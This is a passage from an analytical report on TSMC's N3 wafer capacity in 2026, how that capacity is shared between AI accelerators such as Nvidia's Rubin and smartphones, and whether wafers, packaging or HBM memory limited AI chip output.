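Revenue lags behind wafer starts, so a single quarter's revenue can be a poor guide to capacity. In the first quarter of 2026, N3 revenue fell 5% even though reported capacity was growing. Smartphone revenue dropped 11% that quarter, which probably explains part of the fall. TSMC's inventory also rose from 74 to 80 days, which Huang attributed to the ramp of 2nm and strong demand for 3nm. TSMC was probably putting more N3 wafers into production than it was delivering.

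TSMC doesn't publish how long an N3 wafer takes to make. Inventory days provide indirect evidence, since they measure roughly how long production spending sits in stock before a sale. The figure reached 87 days in the second quarter, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and fell to 82 in the third as wafer shipments increased. These figures suggest a lag of about a quarter, but they can't establish it for N3 because they cover every node and include raw materials.

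If wafer starts grew evenly from 125,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the beginning of October 2026, they would rise by about 6,000 each month. With a lag of three to four months, output would trail starts by 18,000 to 24,000 wafers a month. Most of the wafers started in October would then bring in revenue in early 2027, so TSMC's results for the first quarter of 2027 would be the first that could confirm the 180,000 figure.

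### How TSMC adds capacity

Wei said in April that TSMC was refitting 5nm equipment to process N3 wafers in Tainan, where Fab 18 makes both nodes. Conversion is quicker than building a fab because the cleanroom and workforce are already there. Global Semi Research expected TSMC to add capacity for 25,000 N3 wafers a month at Fab 15B in Taichung within a year by installing N3 tools in existing space.

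Tools converted to N3 no longer make N5 wafers, but N5 sales hadn't fallen by the autumn of 2026. N5's share of wafer revenue dropped from 36% in the first quarter to 28% in the third because the total grew. Multiplying that share by total revenue gives about $13 billion in each of the three quarters. The number of N5 wafers could still have fallen if prices rose.

Wei also mentioned higher productivity, meaning more wafers from the same tools. A 5% gain on 150,000 wafers a month would add 7,500, nearly a third of a standard phase. Outsiders would see no new building, so an estimate that multiplies the number of phases by 25,000 would miss the increase.

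TSMC shares capacity between its 7-nanometre generation (N7), N5 and N3. Fab 15B in Taichung, built for older nodes, had long run at about 70% of capacity but was full by early 2026, according to Global Semi Research. One reason was that some of the equipment for the later stages of production can serve both N5 and N3, which let TSMC move orders there from other fabs. Each step that moves to Taichung frees time on a tool in Tainan. This sharing also makes "N3 capacity" harder to define, since some tools can switch between N5 and N3 from one week to the next.

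New fabs add the most capacity but take the longest. TSMC brought forward the date for one fab between April and October 2026 and added a fourth fab. In *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, Liu reported the addition as a sign of confidence that AI demand will last for years.

| N3 fab | Volume production, as planned in April 2026 | As planned in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, new fab | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
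| Arizona, second fab | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | – | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 | 2028 |

None of these announced fabs adds to the 2026 figure, so forecasts for the end of 2026 that count them are too high. Growth to 180,000 wafers a month has to come from the last phases of Fab 18B, converted and shared tools, and higher productivity.

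The same is largely true of the 210,000 forecast for mid-2027. The new Tainan fab appears to be what Global Semi Research calls phase 9 of Fab 18B. Global Semi Research expected equipment installation to begin in the first quarter of 2027, production to start in late June at the earliest, and output to reach the full 25,000 wafers a month a year later. For 2028 it forecast three more phases and a total above 300,000, but warned that TSMC might use some of that space for 2nm. By October 2026 TSMC had committed to one additional N3 fab in Tainan for that year.

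## Turning N3 wafers into AI chips

Phones had N3 chips from September 2023, but most AI accelerators stayed on 5-nanometre-class processes for another two years or more. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, its main AI chips) use a process called 4NP. TSMC counts such 4nm variants as part of its 5nm generation, according to heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*.

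AI companies had little to gain from moving to N3 earlier, given N3B's cost and early defects. A shortage of logic wafers didn't limit AI chip production either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers (N5 and N3 combined) in 2025. It thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four together.

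In the SemiAnalysis article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) describe all the main accelerator families converging on N3 by 2026. These include AI ASICs, the accelerators that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own use.

### The AI chips on N3

The N3 versions in this table come from analysts. Nvidia, for instance, doesn't name the process in its own description of the Rubin architecture. Most entries are from Chiam and colleagues, and the OpenAI entry is from press reports summarised by TrendForce. "N3 family" means the version is unspecified.

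| Chip | Designer | N3 version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | Nvidia | N3P | Shipped in racks by November 2026 |
| Vera CPU | Nvidia | N3P | Shipped in the same racks |
| TPU v7 | Google, with Broadcom | N3E | In production during 2025 |
| TPU v8 variants | Google | N3 family | Transition due to begin in 2026 |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | N3P | First wafers early in 2026, most output in the second half |
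| MTIA | Meta | N3 family | Much lower volumes than the others |
| MI350X | AMD | N3 family | In production during 2025 |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI, with Broadcom | N3 family | OpenAI's first chip |

Microsoft also appears in a JPMorgan list, reported by Fudzilla, of companies that have booked N3 capacity, but the list doesn't link Microsoft's booking to a particular chip.

Accelerators are only part of the AI demand for N3. In April 2026 TSMC said N3 is also used for base dies in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor, and the base die is the logic chip at the bottom of each stack. In July, TSMC described data-centre CPUs as a growing source of demand for leading-edge silicon, but did not say which node they would use. One such CPU, Nvidia's Vera, uses N3. Chiam and colleagues also include networking chips, such as the NVLink 6 switch that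 connects the GPUs in a Rubin rack.

Some later AI chips will use newer processes than N3. AMD's MI400 uses N2, TSMC's 2-nanometre process, for its compute dies and keeps N3 for the dies underneath and around them. According to press reports relayed by TrendForce, Nvidia plans to make its later Feynman GPU on A16, which TSMC counts as part of the N2 family, and OpenAI's second chip could also use A16. Phone makers are moving to N2 too, which frees some N3 wafers for AI chips.

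### How TSMC divides the wafers

In late 2025 Sohail, citing Commercial Times, reported that Nvidia was adding 35,000 wafers a month to N3 production. TechNode reported at about the same time that Nvidia would get more than 35,000 of the 60,000 wafers TSMC planned to add. Neither account makes clear whether 35,000 is Nvidia's total or an addition to earlier orders. The difference is probably small, since Blackwell doesn't use N3 and Nvidia had ordered few N3 wafers before. It matters more for forecasts that 35,000 looks like the monthly rate at the end of the expansion, so multiplying it by twelve would overstate Nvidia's wafers for 2026.

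The larger number in the Commercial Times story, 160,000 wafers a month, may have begun as a customer's request. JPMorgan reported that Nvidia had asked TSMC to raise N3 production to that level, but JPMorgan itself expected no more than 145,000 by the end of 2026.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting accelerators, the CPUs that accompany them and networking chips. They base these estimates on SemiAnalysis's own models of chip shipments and foundry production. They put smartphone wafer starts for 2026 at 437,000. If TSMC averages 140,000 N3 wafers a month, or about 1.7 million in the year, AI gets roughly a million wafers, smartphones get about a quarter of the total, and PCs and everything else get the remaining 15%.

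Epoch AI's method is easier to inspect, but its estimates stop at the end of 2025. Epoch starts from the number of accelerators each company sold, assumes TSMC finished the wafers for them about ten weeks before the sale, and divides by the number of working chips per wafer. It estimates total supply by converting TSMC's N3 revenue into wafers at $20,000 each, which gives 133,000 N3 wafers a month in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with SemiAnalysis's 128,000. Epoch's 10% share for AI can't be compared directly with SemiAnalysis's 60%, because Epoch includes N5 wafers in the total.

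TSMC's revenue by type of customer product offers a rough check. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, high-performance computing (HPC) rose from 57% to 68% of revenue and smartphones fell from 30% to 21% (the 2026 figures are from 张's transcript). Smartphone revenue barely changed in dollars, from about $9.9 billion to $9.8 billion, so phone makers were still spending about as much as before. HPC revenue grew from about $19 billion to $32 billion, and AI companies accounted for nearly all of TSMC's growth.

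These platform shares cover all of TSMC's revenue, including packaging and other nodes, so they don't show how N3 output is divided. HPC includes PC processors, Blackwell GPUs on 5nm-class wafers and chips on N2, while some smartphone revenue comes from N2 and older nodes. N3 wafers brought in about $13–14 billion in the third quarter of 2026, if wafers made up 85–90% of revenue. Based on the platform figures alone, smartphones could account for anywhere from none of that to more than 70%. The figures are consistent with SemiAnalysis's 60% for AI, but equally consistent with many other numbers.

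The same problem affects a customer ranking in Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, which puts Nvidia's 2025 purchases from TSMC at $23.3 billion and Apple's at $20.7 billion. By these figures, Nvidia became the larger customer before Rubin's main ramp, when most Nvidia chips still used 5nm-class wafers.

### Who gets priority

On the April 2026 call, Wei said that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Several reports suggest otherwise. Wccftech's *TSMC's 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* cites a DigiTimes story that long-term, "loyal" customers are getting their 3nm chips while others face shortages. Chiam and colleagues think AI companies have clear priority over consumer electronics, partly because their larger and more complex chips bring TSMC more money. Apple now has to compete with Nvidia for wafers, according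 to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*.

The way TSMC takes orders could reconcile some of this. According to Culpium, customers tell TSMC how many wafers they need each quarter, TSMC decides how many each will get, and customers pay to lock in their share. Large customers with predictable orders and cash to commit would do well under this system even if TSMC applied the same rules to everyone, but a start-up with an uncertain product would see the result as favouritism.

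### From 35,000 wafers to Rubin GPUs

Nvidia describes each Rubin GPU as two dies at the limit of what a single exposure can print. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each at about 800 mm². About 65 dies of that size fit on a wafer, or 62 if the outer 3 mm is unusable, as Epoch assumes. With 64 dies per wafer and 60% of them usable, the calculation is:

- 35,000 wafers × 64 dies = 2.24 million dies a month
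- 2.24 million dies × 60% = 1.34 million usable dies
- 1.34 million usable dies ÷ 2 per GPU = about 670,000 GPUs a month, or 19 per wafer

The 60% figure is an assumption. Epoch uses yields of 50–85% for advanced nodes, with lower values for larger dies. Each Rubin die appears to have 124 compute blocks, of which Nvidia needs only 112, so a die with a few broken blocks can still go into a product at full specification. If 80% of the die area can tolerate defects in this way, 60% usable dies corresponds to a defect density of 0.32 per square centimetre, or 0.13 if only half can. Both are well below the 0.57 implied for N3B's first months, so 60% is a reasonable guess for N3P and perhaps a cautious one.

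The bigger correction is for the other chips in the rack. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists 72 GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and 36 NVLink switch chips per rack. The GPUs need 144 N3 dies, and each Vera CPU adds one of about the same size. Nobody has given a size for the switch chip, but it is a single large die. Counting it as equal to the others brings the rack to 216 dies. If the 35,000 wafers have to cover all of these, only two-thirds of the wafers go into GPUs. Rubin's separate input/output dies don't change this share if TSMC makes them on a 5nm-class process, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* reports.

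| Usable dies | GPUs a month if every wafer is for GPU dies | GPUs a month if the wafers also cover CPUs and switches |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 336,000 | 224,000 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 373,000 |
| 60% | 672,000 | 448,000 |
| 85% | 952,000 | 635,000 |

SemiAnalysis's numbers imply far fewer GPUs. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 smartphone wafers to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. A quarter is about 109,000 wafers, so each would yield about 6.4 GPUs, which matches the lower figure in the table's 30% row.

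Yield probably doesn't explain all of this. If only 30% of dies were usable, the defect density would be 0.3 to 0.75, and the upper end of that range is worse than N3B at its start. SemiAnalysis may also be counting more N3 silicon per GPU, such as Vera's smaller dies, switches between racks and the chips that drive optical cables. But at a 60% yield, those extras would have to use as much area as three more full-size dies for every GPU, which also seems too much. The explanation is likely some combination of lower yield and extra silicon. For complete systems, 6 to 13 GPUs per wafer is a safer estimate than 19.

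### Why so few Rubins shipped in 2026

A full year at 448,000 GPUs a month would produce 5.4 million. In November, the Japanese broker Nomura cut its 2026 forecast for Rubin and its successor Rubin Ultra from about 2.02 million chips to 1.63 million (杨, 2026, *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*). At 13 GPUs per wafer, 1.63 million chips need about 127,000 wafers, or less than four months of production at 35,000 a month. At SemiAnalysis's ratio, they need 255,000 wafers, or just over seven months of production.

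Timing can explain most of the gap. A wafer probably spends three to four months in the fab, and Epoch allows another ten weeks for packaging, testing and delivery, so wafers started after about the beginning of July would be too late for GPUs sold in 2026. If Nvidia's wafer starts rose evenly from zero in January to 35,000 a month at the end of June, they would total 105,000, enough for 1.3 million GPUs with their CPUs and switches. The even rise is invented, but the result is close to Nomura's forecast without assuming a shortage of other parts.

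The available evidence on the ramp fits this timing. Lee (2026) reported in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* that server suppliers in June expected business to pick up from the third quarter. On 17 November Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin racks had shipped. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that they brought in $20 billion of the company's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to 25 October. Blackwell was evidently still the larger business, as Chiam and colleagues had predicted for the year as a whole.

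The two numbers are much closer for 2027. Nomura forecasts 75,000 Nvidia racks of 72 GPUs each, or 5.4 million GPUs. If all were Rubins, making them would take almost exactly 35,000 wafers a month at a 60% yield, or about 70,000 at SemiAnalysis's ratio. The close match is partly luck, since some racks may still hold Blackwells and Nvidia also sells Rubins outside these racks. But it makes the reported 35,000 plausible as the rate Nvidia needs once Rubin has replaced Blackwell.

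### Wafers, packaging or memory?

In March 2026, there seemed to be a strong case that wafer supply was the limit on AI chip production. TechNode's *TSMC faces broad 3nm capacity shortage fueling supply chain battle* (2026) described TSMC's production as the industry's biggest bottleneck, with Amazon and Microsoft among the companies trying to secure more of it. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of the year. TSMC needed more cleanrooms before it could install more tools.

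AI companies can get around a wafer shortage by outbidding other customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025 because phone and PC makers use the same wafers, which AI companies can bid for. As AI's share of N3 output grows, fewer of these wafers are left. Other customers still take 40% of output when AI's share is 60%, but would take only 14% if it reached 86%.

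Packaging is the least likely bottleneck for 2026. It was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four big designers used 98–99% of TSMC's CoWoS supply. Their share then fell to around 85% as TSMC added capacity. Epoch's sources put CoWoS capacity at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 a year later. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its N3 wafers can fill, and that outside firms can do some of the work.

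Rubin needs a lot of packaging capacity. TweakTown reports a package area of about four full exposures, compared with 3.3 for Blackwell. Just under ten such packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, by the same formula as for dies. The 670,000 GPUs a month from the simple calculation would therefore need about 69,000 CoWoS wafers, or 63–77% of TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026. In 2025, Nvidia used about 59% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for all its products. At 448,000 GPUs a month, it would need 42–51%, which is far more realistic. If Nvidia put all 35,000 N3 wafers into GPU dies, packaging could become the limit again.

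Memory was already scarce when the year began. Epoch estimates that the four designers took 97% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025, and all three major suppliers had effectively sold out. HBM also competes with ordinary memory for factory space, and it takes about three times as much wafer area per bit, according to Chiam and colleagues. Ordinary memory had become so expensive that suppliers no longer earned more by making HBM.

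Rubin carries up to 288 GB of HBM, no more than the last Blackwell version. But it uses the newer HBM4, and Nvidia asked for speeds that suppliers struggled to reach. By June, TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* was arguing that the limit had moved from packaging to HBM allocation. The same month, Morgan Stanley called memory the main bottleneck for AI infrastructure, according to the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. The bank had confirmed that Nvidia would ship some Rubin racks with less ordinary memory than planned, and blamed supply rather than weak demand. In August, TrendForce's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E* reported that Nvidia was considering reducing the HBM in Rubin Ultra.

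Nomura's November cut is the most direct evidence of what held Rubin back. 金融界's *野村证券下调英伟达Rubin系列2026年供应预测* (2026) lists problems with HBM4, heat-spreading lids and circuit boards as the causes, with some racks slipping from the end of 2026 into early 2027. It doesn't list wafers, which suggests that memory and other components limited Rubin late in the year, while N3 wafers remained the limit for customers who couldn't get an allocation at all. Easing one shortage can also lead to another. Chiam and colleagues warned in March that if phone makers freed up any wafers, AI companies would soon need more HBM.

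TSMC had already made any Rubin dies that were waiting for HBM4 at the end of 2026, so their N3 wafers will count towards its output for 2026, but the finished GPUs will count towards Nvidia's sales for 2027. Dividing 2026 GPU sales by 2026 wafers would therefore make the yield look worse than it is.
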